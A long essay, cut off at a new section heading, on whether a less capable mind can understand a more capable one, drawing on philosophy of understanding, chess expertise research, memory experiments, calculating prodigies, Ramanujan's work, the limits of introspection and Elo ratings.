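# Can a Lesser Mind Understand a Greater One?

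## What would it be to understand a mind more powerful than one's own?

Whether a less capable mind can understand a more capable one is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and its limits. It arises wherever people rely on results they could not have reached themselves, as when a student works through a great mathematician's proof or a chess player studies the games of a program that no human can beat. For centuries theologians asked a version of the question about God. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "understand", which covers several achievements that usually occur together but can occur separately, as a single chess move can show.

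A beginner is watching a master play chess. The opponent's king is in a corner, next to two of its own pawns and one empty square. The master moves her queen, the strongest piece on the board, onto that square, and seems to be giving it away. The king cannot take the queen because the master's knight guards the square, so the opponent's rook has to. The knight then moves to attack the king, and the game is over because no piece can capture the knight and the king's own rook now fills the only square it could have moved to.

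The beginner could achieve any of five things. The easiest is *accepting* that the queen move was good because a master played it and won. The second is *checking* that it wins. The opponent had only one legal reply, and after the knight's jump there are only three squares next to the king to examine, so anyone who knows the rules can do this in a minute. *Understanding why* the move wins is harder, because it requires seeing that the king's own defenders block its escape and that the master gave up her queen to draw the rook onto the last free square. A beginner who sees this can tell that the trick would fail if one of the pawns were missing, because the king could escape through the gap. *Understanding how* means knowing the process by which the master arrived at the move. *Discovering* means finding such a move in one's own game, without any hint that there is one to find.

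These do not form a strict order. A patient beginner can check the win move by move without seeing why it works. He can also see exactly why the move wins without knowing whether she calculated it or recognised it from dozens of earlier games, since the move is right for the same reasons either way. A program that tries every legal sequence will find the move, but it is at least doubtful that the program understands why the move wins. Checking can also be hard. Many of the sacrifices that chess players most admire lead only to a slightly better position twenty moves later, so there is no short line to check, and the beginner may only be able to accept that the move is good.

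In this section, a tyro is a beginner, and a prodigy is anyone who reaches results in a field that the tyro cannot reach. Nobody disputes that a tyro can accept those results, but a tyro who learned to discover all of them would no longer be a tyro. The interesting forms of understanding lie between these extremes, and how much of that understanding a tyro can achieve depends partly on what makes the prodigy better.

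### What makes one mind more powerful than another

Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method*, wished that he could match some other people in quickness of thought, clearness of imagination and fullness of memory, and he knew of no other qualities that make a mind better. He took reason to be complete in every human being. On that view, people's minds differ only in how much they have of those three qualities. He drew the encouraging moral that slow travellers who keep to the straight road can get further than runners who leave it.

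A lesser mind seems able to understand a greater one if the two differ only in speed. Suppose a prodigy thinks exactly as a novice does, but a thousand times faster. The novice would need about seventeen hours to think what she thinks in a minute. He could understand every line of a transcript of her thoughts, though he would find it tedious.

A gap in working memory, the amount a mind can hold at once, is a little different. Pencil and paper make up for some of it. Whether they make up for all of it depends on whether understanding an argument requires holding the whole argument in mind at once or only being able to answer questions about any part on demand. People still disagree about this, as discussed below.

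Depth of search is also a matter of quantity, but the quantities grow quickly. A chess player typically has around thirty legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. At one sequence a second, that would take 23 years, so a beginner could do it only in principle.

A mind can also be more powerful because it has better concepts. Suppose the transcript of the prodigy's thoughts contains the line "the dark squares around his king are weak, so my bishop is worth more than his rook". The novice knows which squares are dark but not what it means for them to be weak, and studying the sentence for another seventeen hours will not teach him. A teacher may be able to give him the concept, but a more troubling possibility is that a mind like his cannot acquire it at all.

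A gap in concepts also causes a more basic problem than a gap in speed. In *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, Grimm (2019) imagines Carlo telling Robin that phonemes can take variant allophones. If Robin has never met those terms from linguistics, she does not come to know what Carlo knows. She can only trust that his sentence is true, which Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, distinguishes from believing what the sentence expresses. So a tyro who lacks the prodigy's concepts may be unable, strictly speaking, to accept her result, and may accept only that she has one.

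A gap in concepts is easy to mistake for a gap in speed when seen from outside. A chess player who has the concept of a smothered king looks at three moves where a beginner looks at hundreds, so to the beginner she just seems fast.

### What philosophers mean by understanding

Understanding has to do with connections between pieces of knowledge. A person can know that it is raining and know next to nothing about rain. According to *Understanding* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers largely neglected understanding in favour of knowledge until late in the twentieth century. One reason they were suspicious of it was that it looked like a feeling, the "aha" when something clicks. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt answered that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Work by the psychologist Frank Keil supports him, since it found that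 people commonly think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, and turn out to be badly wrong. A beginner can likewise feel that they have understood the master's game when they haven't.

So we need a test of understanding, and Alison Hills's fits the chess case best. In her view, to understand why something is so is to have what she calls cognitive control over the reason and the thing it explains. Someone with that control can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a new case where the facts differ. In her example, I might believe that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but believe it only because someone told me, with a dim idea of how the duty bears on the giving. I could then state the reason without understanding why giving is right. Grimm gives the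 example of a window that broke because a brick hit it. Someone who understands this can work out that a drop of rain would not have broken it.

Some philosophers doubt that these abilities set understanding apart from knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge already requires abilities (to know that the light is red, one has to be able to notice when it is not), and Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". They may be right, but it hardly matters for tyros and prodigies. A tyro who can say what happens when the pawn is missing is better off than one who can't, whether or not the difference deserves a separate name.

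De Regt's own account is different. He holds that a scientific theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing the exact calculation. According to *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he makes this depend above all on the scientists' skills. A theory is therefore intelligible only relative to particular people. He and Hills seem to disagree about a chess beginner who answers every question about altered positions correctly, but only by working through all the legal moves on paper. The beginner arguably has the control Hills asks for. By de Regt's standard, carried over from physics to chess, he does not understand, because he never sees roughly how things will go before he has worked them out. This is the disagreement about paper and working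 memory again, and de Regt's position makes understanding harder for slow thinkers to achieve. But de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, hold that which theories are intelligible can change over time, so a theory that is unintelligible to everyone now could become intelligible later.

Catherine Elgin's view is more favorable to limited minds. She argues in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022) that a model which departs from the truth can give an understanding that the full truth would not, because too much information hides the pattern. *True Enough*, a review of her earlier book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of an astronomer who treats planets as points without size. If Elgin is right, the rough rules a master gives to pupils, each false in many positions, might be a genuine form of understanding. A reply in *Mind*,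 *True Enough, by Catherine Z. Elgin* (2020), argues that her main argument fails and that her view rules out a range of simple comparisons of understanding. The second objection matters here because the subject is comparative. We want to be able to say that the master understands the position better than the pupil with the rough rule, and that this is partly because more of her beliefs about it are true.

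Mathematicians also disagree about what understanding is. A number theorist's 2026 essay in Boston Review collects recent definitions of mathematical understanding, and no two agree. One defines it as the ability to carry out reasoning successfully, which is close to Hills's view. Another defines it as the rational reconstruction of the plan underlying a proof. A plan doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between why and how, because it belongs partly to the argument and partly to whoever designed it. But a reconstructed plan need not be the one the prodigy followed, since she may have stumbled on the proof and tidied it afterwards.

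### Why explanations are harder to hand over than facts

Even if the prodigy understands why her move wins, she may not be able to give the tyro that understanding just by telling. Telling works well for facts, such as that the next train comes at 4:15, but the classical scholar Myles Burnyeat argued that understanding does not pass from one person to another in this way. Grimm quotes his example of a schoolboy who knows, because his teacher said so, that certain propositions make up a proof of a theorem. The boy still does not see how the propositions fit together, and he can only come to see that for himself.

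Hills's further reason is that if understanding is an ability, it should be about as hard to pass on as other abilities, such as swimming, which hardly anyone learns from a textbook. Duncan Pritchard's much-discussed case fits both arguments. A father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy can repeat the cause, but he does not understand why the house burned down, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

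Grimm thinks philosophers have reached this conclusion by considering too narrow a range of examples. They compare telling someone an easy fact with telling someone about quantum mechanics. He was once waiting at Paddington Station in London when he heard an announcement that a passenger's illness had delayed the train to King's Cross, and he understood at once why there was no train. Answering "Why are you late?" with "Traffic" also seems to convey understanding, in a single word. Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, gives an example that closely resembles a chess sacrifice. A baseball pitcher deliberately throws four bad balls and gives the batter a free walk to first base, which baffles a newcomer in the stands until a friend explains that this batter is dangerous and the next one is weak. Boyd argues that some understanding is easy for a particular hearer, given what that hearer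 already knows, and that telling is enough in such cases.

Grimm concludes that the hearer's readiness makes the difference. The same is true of plain facts, as the example of Robin and her allophones shows. Hazlett adds that the "only for yourself" argument proves too much, since nobody can believe something for you either, yet people pass beliefs to each other all the time. He is also unsure whether there is any sense in which Pritchard's boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why.

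The objection seems sound against the claim that understanding can never pass by word of mouth, but it helps the beginner less than one might hope. The words "smothered mate" would fully explain the queen sacrifice to a club player, just as "traffic" explains a late arrival to anyone who knows about roads, but they would explain nothing to the beginner. Grimm himself allows that no amount of coaxing can guarantee that a hearer sees the connection, and Hazlett sets mathematical understanding aside as raising questions of its own. The old view survives roughly as the claim that one telling carries a hearer only a short step beyond what he already grasps. The examples of trains and traffic do not settle whether enough short steps would lead the beginner to the prodigy's reasons, which is a question about teaching.

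### Aquinas's triangle and Descartes's mountain

The contrast between being told something and seeing it for oneself is much older than this literature. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas asked whether the blessed in heaven, who see God's essence, comprehend him. His *Summa Theologiae* defines comprehending a thing as knowing it as well as it can be known, and gives the example that a triangle's three angles add up to two right angles. A man who believes this because wise men teach it is right, but only a man who can demonstrate it comprehends it.

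Aquinas then points out that the believer knows every part of the proposition: what a triangle is, what two right angles are, and that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles. But he does not know it as fully as it can be known. He may even think, reasonably, that a demonstration exists, without having one. A novice who trusts that the master had her reasons is in much the same position. In *Of God and His Creatures*, the English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas specifies that the demonstration has to show the cause, which makes comprehending a proposition closer to understanding why it is true than to checking that it is.

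His argument that no creature can comprehend God depends on God being infinite. He holds that a thing is knowable to the degree that it is actual, so an infinite God is infinitely knowable. A created intellect receives only a finite light to know by, so it always falls short. Even if his premises are true, the argument does not apply to chess masters, because even a prodigy is finite. His definition of comprehension can therefore be used for human minds without his conclusion that comprehension is impossible.

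Descartes put the same thought in more physical terms in a letter of 27 May 1630 to his friend Marin Mersenne, which Jonathan Bennett includes in *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013). He wrote that we can know that God is infinite and all-powerful, although a finite soul cannot grasp it, just as we can touch a mountain but cannot put our arms around it as we could around a tree. For Descartes, knowing something requires only touching it with one's thought, while grasping it requires embracing it.

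A novice who has checked the queen sacrifice knows that it works, even if he doesn't fully grasp why. In Descartes's terms, he has touched the mountain without getting his arms around it. Descartes thought this was our position with God, but not with mathematics. Six weeks earlier he had told Mersenne that we can grasp every mathematical truth if we turn our minds to it, which would make every theorem a tree we can get our arms around. That is harder to believe now. The essay in Boston Review describes a nightmare common among mathematicians, in which an AI settles the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, with a million-line proof that marks the defeat of human understanding. Descartes could reply that the hypothesis itself is short and that people grasp it well enough, but the reason it is true may be much harder to grasp.

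### What a "yes" and a "no" would have to show

Anyone who claims that a lesser mind can understand a greater one needs an example in which the lesser mind remains the lesser. A novice who becomes a prodigy after twenty years of study doesn't qualify, because he now understands an equal. The novice must still be unable to find the prodigy's result himself, yet be able to explain it in his own words and say what would follow if the facts were different. Because the question is about understanding a mind and not only its results, a full "yes" also requires him to grasp the process behind the prodigy's move well enough to say what she would make of an altered position, or what sort of position would mislead her.

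A "no" can be practical or absolute. Either is a stronger claim than that the novice could not have found the move himself, which is true by definition, or that he does not understand it yet. A practical "no" means that he would need more hours, paper or lessons than a human life contains, and arithmetic like the 23 years above can sometimes support it. An absolute "no" needs an argument that no amount of these would ever be enough. That argument would have to hold between two finite minds, and Aquinas's does not.

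## How do prodigies reach their results, and can others follow them?

Some of the best evidence about how prodigies think comes from chess, where ratings measure each player's strength fairly exactly. In the 1930s and 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players, including some of the world's best, to think aloud while they chose a move. The grandmasters didn't look much further ahead than the others. Summarising his results, *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that masters searched through about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps even fewer. But they mostly considered good moves, while weaker players spent a lot of time analysing bad ones. The weaker players were still strong amateurs, and beginners might have searched quite differently. De Groot remarked that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood more of a position after five seconds than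 a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

De Groot found a large difference in memory between stronger and weaker chess players. He showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and then asked them to reconstruct it on an empty board. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces on the right squares, and weaker players did much worse.

Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. On positions from the middle of a game, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the same pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master can't simply have had a better memory than other people.

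### How chunking works

Chase and Simon proposed that masters remember groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Through years of play and study, a master stores a great many familiar groups in long-term memory, such as a castled king behind its row of pawns, and he can recognise several of them at a glance in a new position. His short-term memory holds only a handful of items, like everyone else's, but an item can be a label for a whole group. When he sets up the board again, he uses each label in turn to recall the pieces in that group. A beginner knows few such groups, so the same handful of items covers far fewer pieces. Similarly, readers of English can remember the fifteen letters of "knight takes rook" after one look, but not fifteen letters of an unfamiliar alphabet.

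Chase and Simon timed the gaps between pieces to find out where one chunk ended and the next began. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other were usually related, for example because they stood side by side or one defended the other. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related about as often as chance would predict. The theory implied that strong and weak players would recall the same number of chunks, with the master's being larger, but the master also recalled more chunks (nearly eight on average, against about five for the beginner). A later retest, *Expert Chess Memory*, confirmed the two-second boundary but found that masters used much larger chunks than Chase and Simon's master had in 1973. Its explanation is that masters also store large templates of whole types of position.

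Textbooks overstated the collapse of the masters' advantage on random boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest group recalled more from random boards than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was the 1973 study, which tested only three people. The advantage is small, at about one extra piece for every 400 rating points, compared with about five on real positions. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found the same in other fields, including music and programming. The correlation between expertise and recall of scrambled material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for missing studies with weak results. Chunking can explain this too, because a few familiar groups of pieces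 appear on a random board by chance, and masters know more of these groups.

Weak chess players can follow all of this and learn what sort of process makes a master quick. But they can't follow that process in a particular position, because they lack the master's chunks. The master may not be able to help much either, since Chase and Simon thought this kind of perception is too fast for players to observe in themselves.

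### The student who remembered eighty digits

In 1978 the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson began paying a student, Steve Faloon, to remember numbers. Ericsson recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that Faloon was about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find. An experimenter read him random digits at one per second, and he repeated them in order. Like most people, he could manage about seven. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit.

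Faloon's score jumped on the fifth day. He was a good long-distance runner and had started to hear the digits as race times. He turned 3492 into 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, which was close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages and dates for groups that could not be times, so that 1943 became "near the end of World War II". He also learned to combine his groups of three or four digits into larger groups, which kept them in order. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) that he reached 79 digits after more than 230 hours of practice.

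Chase and Ericsson asked Faloon after each trial what he had been thinking, and they also tested his reports (*Skilled Memory*, 1980). When they gave him sequences that could not be race times, at a stage when he had no other code, his score fell by a fifth on one measure and almost to its starting level on another. When they gave him only race times, his average rose from 15.3 digits to 19.5. They also turned his rules into a computer program, which correctly predicted how he would code between 85% and 95% of sequences. His memory span for consonants stayed at about six letters.

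This comes very close to the full "yes" that the previous section asked for. The experimenters could predict how Faloon would handle an altered sequence and what sort he would fail to remember, even though they couldn't remember eighty digits themselves. Readers of this account also understand his method well enough to predict that 3492 would be easier for him than 3892 in those early weeks, because no race time has 89 seconds in it, but they would still get stuck at about seven digits if they tried the task.

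The method can also be taught. In *Skill and Working Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1982) report teaching Faloon's system to a second runner, who reached 68 digits. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes a programme based on their theory that trained two young adults with average memories, using strings of 80 to 90 digits. Repetition alone seems to do much less. Chase and Ericsson mention a subject who never found such a code, hardly improved and gave up after a couple of weeks.

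### Calculating prodigies, and what practice leaves out

Lightning calculators, who do long sums in their heads, look more like prodigies than Faloon did. Arthur Benjamin was 20 when Chase and Ericsson studied him, and he could square a four-digit number in about 30 seconds. His method rests on a piece of school algebra. For any numbers A and d,

A² = (A + d)(A − d) + d²

He chooses d so that one of the two brackets becomes a round number. To square 3,456, he takes d as 456, and the problem becomes 3,000 × 3,912, which is 11,736,000, plus the square of 456. He squares 456 the same way, with d as 44. That gives 500 × 412, or 206,000, plus the square of 44, which he knows by heart is 1,936. The total is 11,943,936. To remember some of these numbers while he works out others, he turns digits into consonants and the consonants into words. The 736 in 11,736,000 becomes "key mug".

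Anyone who can follow the algebra understands why the answer is right and roughly how Benjamin got it. Alexander Aitken, a professor of mathematics at Edinburgh, is harder to follow. In *An Exceptional Talent for Calculative Thinking* (1962), Hunter asked him for 1/851 as a decimal. Aitken saw instantly that 851 is 23 × 37. He knew that 1/37 is 0.027027 and so on, and he divided that by 23, three digits at a time. He also knew before he began that the decimals would repeat every 66 places. Those of 1/37 repeat every 3 places and those of 1/23 every 22, and 66 is the smallest number divisible by both 3 and 22.

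Each of these steps is easy to understand, but it is hard to see how Aitken chose this plan from the many he knew. Hunter found that Aitken could usually justify his choice afterwards, but had little or no awareness of comparing the alternatives when he made it. Hunter likened Aitken's step-by-step reports to written instructions for tying a shoelace, which leave out most of what the fingers do.

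Practice accounts for a lot of this. Benjamin reckoned that he had practised for several hours a day since he was about six. Howe, in *Genius Explained*, makes a similar case about Mozart. At fourteen, Mozart is supposed to have written out Allegri's *Miserere* after hearing it once or twice. Howe points out that the piece is very repetitive, and that a boy who had spent his life among musicians would have heard familiar patterns where other people heard thousands of separate notes. He also cites a survey in which 73 of 76 famous composers produced no major work before the tenth year of their careers. But he admits that none of this explains how anyone could write *Don Giovanni*.

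Practice alone doesn't explain why people improve at such different rates. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli reported in 2007 that one of the Argentinian chess players they surveyed had become a master after about 3,000 hours of practice, while another had needed more than 23,000. *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition* describes a champion mental calculator, G.M., who had competed for more than 25 years and also scored above the 99.9th percentile on tests of reasoning and mental speed, so his case can't separate talent from practice. Aaryan Shukla gives stronger reason to doubt that hours of practice explain everything. He won the Mental Calculation World Cup at twelve, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Teenage math whiz adds 100 4-digit numbers in 30 seconds* (2025), when he had been alive for less than half as long as G.M. had been competing.

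The most recent large review also counts against explaining top performance by hours of practice alone. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) looked at top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players, and found that exceptional children and world-class adults are mostly different people. The best adults had tended to practise several disciplines when young and to improve gradually. Fortune (2026), which puts the evidence at 19 studies and about 34,000 high achievers, quotes the finding that at the highest adult levels, peak performance correlates negatively with early performance. I'd be cautious about that correlation, because everyone in such a group has already reached the top, so those who started slowly must have had something else in their favour.

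We can understand how a prodigy calculates without knowing how much of the skill comes from talent and how much from practice. Nobody knows exactly why Benjamin became so good at squaring numbers, but his method is clear. Talent may determine who can invent a method or use it quickly, but anyone who can follow the algebra can understand it.

### Ramanujan's letters

Calculating is a narrow skill, and *Professional mathematicians do not differ from others in the symbolic numerical distance* distinguishes it from the ability to discover new mathematics. The most famous prodigy at discovering new mathematics is Srinivasa Ramanujan. He was a 25-year-old clerk in Madras, without a degree, when he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in January 1913. He had learned much of his mathematics from a book that listed thousands of theorems with little proof, and his letter was similar, with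 about 120 results and almost no proofs.

Hardy wondered at first whether the letter was a fraud. He spent an evening going through it with his colleague J. E. Littlewood. He recognised some of the formulas, and he could prove others, though with more trouble than he had expected. A few defeated him completely. One of these concerns a continued fraction, which is a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on without end:

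1 / (1 + e^(−2π) / (1 + e^(−4π) / (1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (1 + √5)/2) × e^(2π/5)

A beginner with a calculator can work out both sides, and each comes to about 0.998136. That is good evidence for the formula, but it doesn't prove it or explain why the two sides should be equal. Hardy later said that formulas like this had to be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. His reasoning was sensible, but the same letter also contained false claims about prime numbers.

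Other mathematicians gradually supplied the missing proofs of Ramanujan's results. G. N. Watson published proofs of some of the continued fractions in 1929. Between 1985 and 1998, Bruce Berndt published five volumes covering the more than 3,000 results in Ramanujan's notebooks, nearly all of which are correct. So people who could not have found these results now understand why they hold.

Hardy wrote that Ramanujan reached his results by "a process of mingled argument, intuition, and induction" and could give no coherent account of it. Ramanujan credited his family's goddess, Namagiri, with giving him formulas in dreams. Hardy did not believe the process was mystical, and thought that all mathematicians think in fundamentally much the same way.

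A story told by Ramanujan's friend P. C. Mahalanobis, later a well-known statistician, illustrates the difficulty. Mahalanobis read him a puzzle from a magazine. A man lives on a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1 upwards. The house numbers to his left add up to the same total as those to his right. Which house is his? Ramanujan, who was cooking vegetables, immediately dictated a continued fraction that solves the puzzle for streets of every possible length.

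The man lives at number 204 in a street of 288 houses, and anyone can check that the numbers on each side add up to 20,706. With a little algebra it is also possible to see why a continued fraction helps. If he lives at house m in a street of n houses, the condition reduces to m² = n(n + 1)/2, which is the same as

(2n + 1)² − 2(2m)² = 1

So the fraction (2n + 1)/2m, when squared, has to be very close to 2. The continued fraction for √2 gives closer and closer approximations, including 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408. The last of these gives n = 288 and m = 204. A reader who follows this can use the next suitable fraction, 3363/2378, to find the right house in a street of 1,681.

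Mahalanobis asked Ramanujan how he had done it. Ramanujan replied that as soon as he heard the problem, he knew the answer had to be a continued fraction. He then asked himself which one, and the answer came to his mind. The algebra above explains why he was right, but it may be very different from what went on in his head.

### Mock theta functions

In January 1920, about three months before he died, Ramanujan wrote to Hardy about some new objects that he called mock theta functions. He gave 17 examples. Each is an infinite series in a variable q, and one of them begins

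1 + q/(1 + q)² + q⁴/((1 + q)²(1 + q²)²) + …

Mathematicians already knew ordinary theta functions and valued them for a hidden symmetry. A certain change of variable leaves the function unchanged except for a simple factor. This symmetry also controls how fast the function grows as q approaches particular points on the edge of the region where the series makes sense. Near any one of these points, each of Ramanujan's series grows just as some theta function does, but he said that no single theta function would match it near all of them.

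Watson proved some facts about these functions in the 1930s, and in 1976 George Andrews found more of them among Ramanujan's late papers in a Cambridge library. But nobody could say what the examples had in common until Sander Zwegers's doctoral thesis of 2002. Mock theta functions lack the full symmetry, because applying it to one leaves an error. Zwegers showed how to construct a second function that leaves the opposite error, so that the two together have the full symmetry. Mathematicians could then produce new examples at will. In 2006 Kathrin Bringmann and Ken Ono used the theory to prove an exact formula for the coefficients of the series above.

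That is understanding why, and a very good case of it by Hills's standard, since people can now apply the reasons to new examples. It probably does not show how Ramanujan found the functions. Zwegers's second function is not a power series in q, nothing like it appears in the letter, and the general theory it belongs to was developed after Ramanujan's death. The letter does show that he was asking whether a series that looks like a theta function near every one of those points must be a theta function plus some small remainder. He may have looked for exceptions by manipulating series and estimating their growth, which he was extraordinarily good at, but we don't know why he tried these 17. In India he had done much of his work on a slate, because paper was expensive, and copied only the results into his notebooks.

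### Why a prodigy's own account may be wrong

Even if Ramanujan had left a full account of his methods, we would have reason to treat it carefully. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people are often wrong about what caused their own choices and ideas. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

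Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier that is closer to mathematical discovery. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and set one cord swinging, as if by accident. Most of them soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, but few mentioned his hint when he asked where the idea had come from. One participant, a psychology professor, said that he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain an idea in this way offer a plausible theory of what might have caused it, much as an onlooker would.

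There is similar doubt about how some calculating prodigies get their results. Daniel Tammet has described seeing numbers as landscapes. *Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism* reports that Ronald Doerfler timed him as he recited the decimals of 13/97. Divisions by 97 all produce the same cycle of 96 digits from different starting points, so a performer can memorise the cycle in blocks, and someone who did so should slow down between them. Tammet did, and Doerfler concluded that an ordinary memory technique was a much more likely explanation. The pauses are better evidence of Tammet's method than his description is, though they can't show what he experiences.

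Researchers can compare a computer program's account of its method with the actual process more directly than they can a person's. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from text written by people. The pathways the researchers found do not look like the schoolbook method, though the tracing relies on a simplified copy of the model and may miss part of the process.

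The model's answer correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95, and a student could learn addition from it. It is wrong only about how the model reached the sum. So a novice who wants to understand why a result holds loses nothing if the prodigy misremembers how she found it, as long as her reasons are sound.

Self-reports can also be useful evidence of how prodigies reach their results. Faloon's held up very well when Chase and Ericsson tested them. Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report what they are attending to if asked during the task or straight afterwards, and that they go wrong mainly when they have to explain the causes of their thoughts. Faloon was attending to the words "near-record mile", so he could report them. Aitken could report that 851 is 23 × 37, but he could not attend to the process that picked out this fact.

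### Which feats ordinary minds can follow

Outsiders understand Faloon's feat best. They know how he did it in enough detail to predict his failures, and other people have learned to do something similar. They understand Benjamin's squaring almost as well, and algebra also explains why his answers are right. They understand only in general terms how Aitken and the chess masters got their results. They know that these experts relied mostly on recognition, but can't say why a particular plan or move occurred to one of them at a particular moment. Mathematicians understand why nearly all of Ramanujan's results hold, but have very little idea how he found them.

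The difficulty of explaining how Ramanujan reached his results may come partly from a lack of evidence, and not only from the distance between his mind and everyone else's. Chase and Ericsson could read Faloon new digits for two years and change them whenever they had a new theory. No one can test Ramanujan that way, because he died in 1920, and he had erased the work on his slate. But Hardy, who worked beside him for several years and was one of the best mathematicians of his time, could not explain how he did it either.

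## How can a weaker mind tell that another is stronger?

Hardy could not explain how Ramanujan found his formulas, but he could tell that Ramanujan was an extraordinary mathematician. People often make similar judgements about surgeons, lawyers and chess opponents whose thinking they can't follow. They may judge by how impressive the work seems or by results, such as who wins. When the gap in ability is large, results are usually the better guide.

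### Do levels far above one's own look the same?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about judging minds by impression in *The Level Above Mine* (2008). He lent a friend a textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, and the friend said Jaynes was like a thousand-year-old vampire. (In fantasy novels, vampires grow more powerful with age.) Yudkowsky asked whether he gave the same impression, and the friend said he didn't. So the friend could rank the two men, at least in his own mind.

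Yudkowsky thinks that people generally can't tell apart levels of intelligence too far above their own. As an example, he recalls someone earnestly telling him that he was bright and ought to go to college. He suggests that everyone more than about one standard deviation above you may start to become hard to tell apart, but he calls this "just a cool-sounding wild guess". (On a bell curve, one standard deviation separates an average person from someone who scores higher than 84% of people.) In a follow-up, *Above-Average AI Scientists*, he adds that anyone who finds every professor impressive won't see the differences between professors.

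These are anecdotes, and they have two weaknesses. An impression that agrees with someone's reputation may come from the reputation. Ranking people by level also assumes that intelligence has a single scale. When another friend named the mathematician John Conway as more intelligent than Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky wondered whether Conway's brain was just specialised differently. Chess ratings avoid both problems because they measure one ability and depend only on results.

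The usual rating system takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. If your opponent's rating is d points above yours, your expected score per game, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

*Some comments on the Rating system*, from the International Chess Federation (FIDE), gives this formula as a close approximation to the tables FIDE uses. Your expected score is half a point against an equal and 0.24 against someone rated 200 points higher.

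Suppose a chess beginner rated 1000 plays a strong club player rated 2000 and one of the world's best grandmasters, rated 2800. He can expect to score about one point in 317 games against the club player and one in 31,600 against the grandmaster. The grandmaster is about a hundred times harder to score against, but the beginner will see almost nothing but defeats against either. If we ignore draws, his chance of losing a hundred games in a row is 73% against the club player and 99.7% against the grandmaster, so he can learn very little from a hundred straight defeats about which of them he has been playing. He would have to lose about 950 in a row before he could rule out the club player at the usual 5% significance level.

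FIDE has the same difficulty. Its rating regulations (FIDE, 2023) describe the rating difference after a score of zero or 100% as "necessarily indeterminate", and the table lists a notional 800. In September 2025, FIDE also changed how it calculates the ratings of players rated 2650 or higher. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) reports that these players now gain nothing for beating anyone more than 735 points below them. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a 2650 grandmaster playing someone rated 1900. The grandmaster's expected score is exactly 100%, so his rating would not rise however many such opponents he beat.

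Levels don't merge at any particular distance, though. Over twenty games, a player can expect to score about 4.8 against someone rated 200 points higher and 1.8 against someone rated 400 points higher, a noticeable difference. With enough games, he could tell any two levels apart. So Yudkowsky is right that higher levels blur, but they blur gradually, and how much depends on the amount of evidence. The ratings can't be used to test Yudkowsky's guess about one standard deviation, because it was about impressions, not scores.

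The beginner can find out much more quickly by having the two stronger players play each other. The grandmaster is rated 800 points above the other player and so has an expected score of 0.99 points a game, which means a single game will nearly always show who is stronger. The beginner can tell from the result without understanding any of the moves.

The beginner can also ask for a handicap. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, measures how much stronger Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, is than another player by the number of pieces he would have to give up for an even game. If the beginner sometimes beats the club player when given an extra queen, but never beats the grandmaster on the same terms, his own games show him that the grandmaster is stronger. The same page adds that a move that looks bad is sometimes a real mistake when a slightly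 better player makes it, but if Carlsen makes it, you have probably missed something.

### Judging other people's answers

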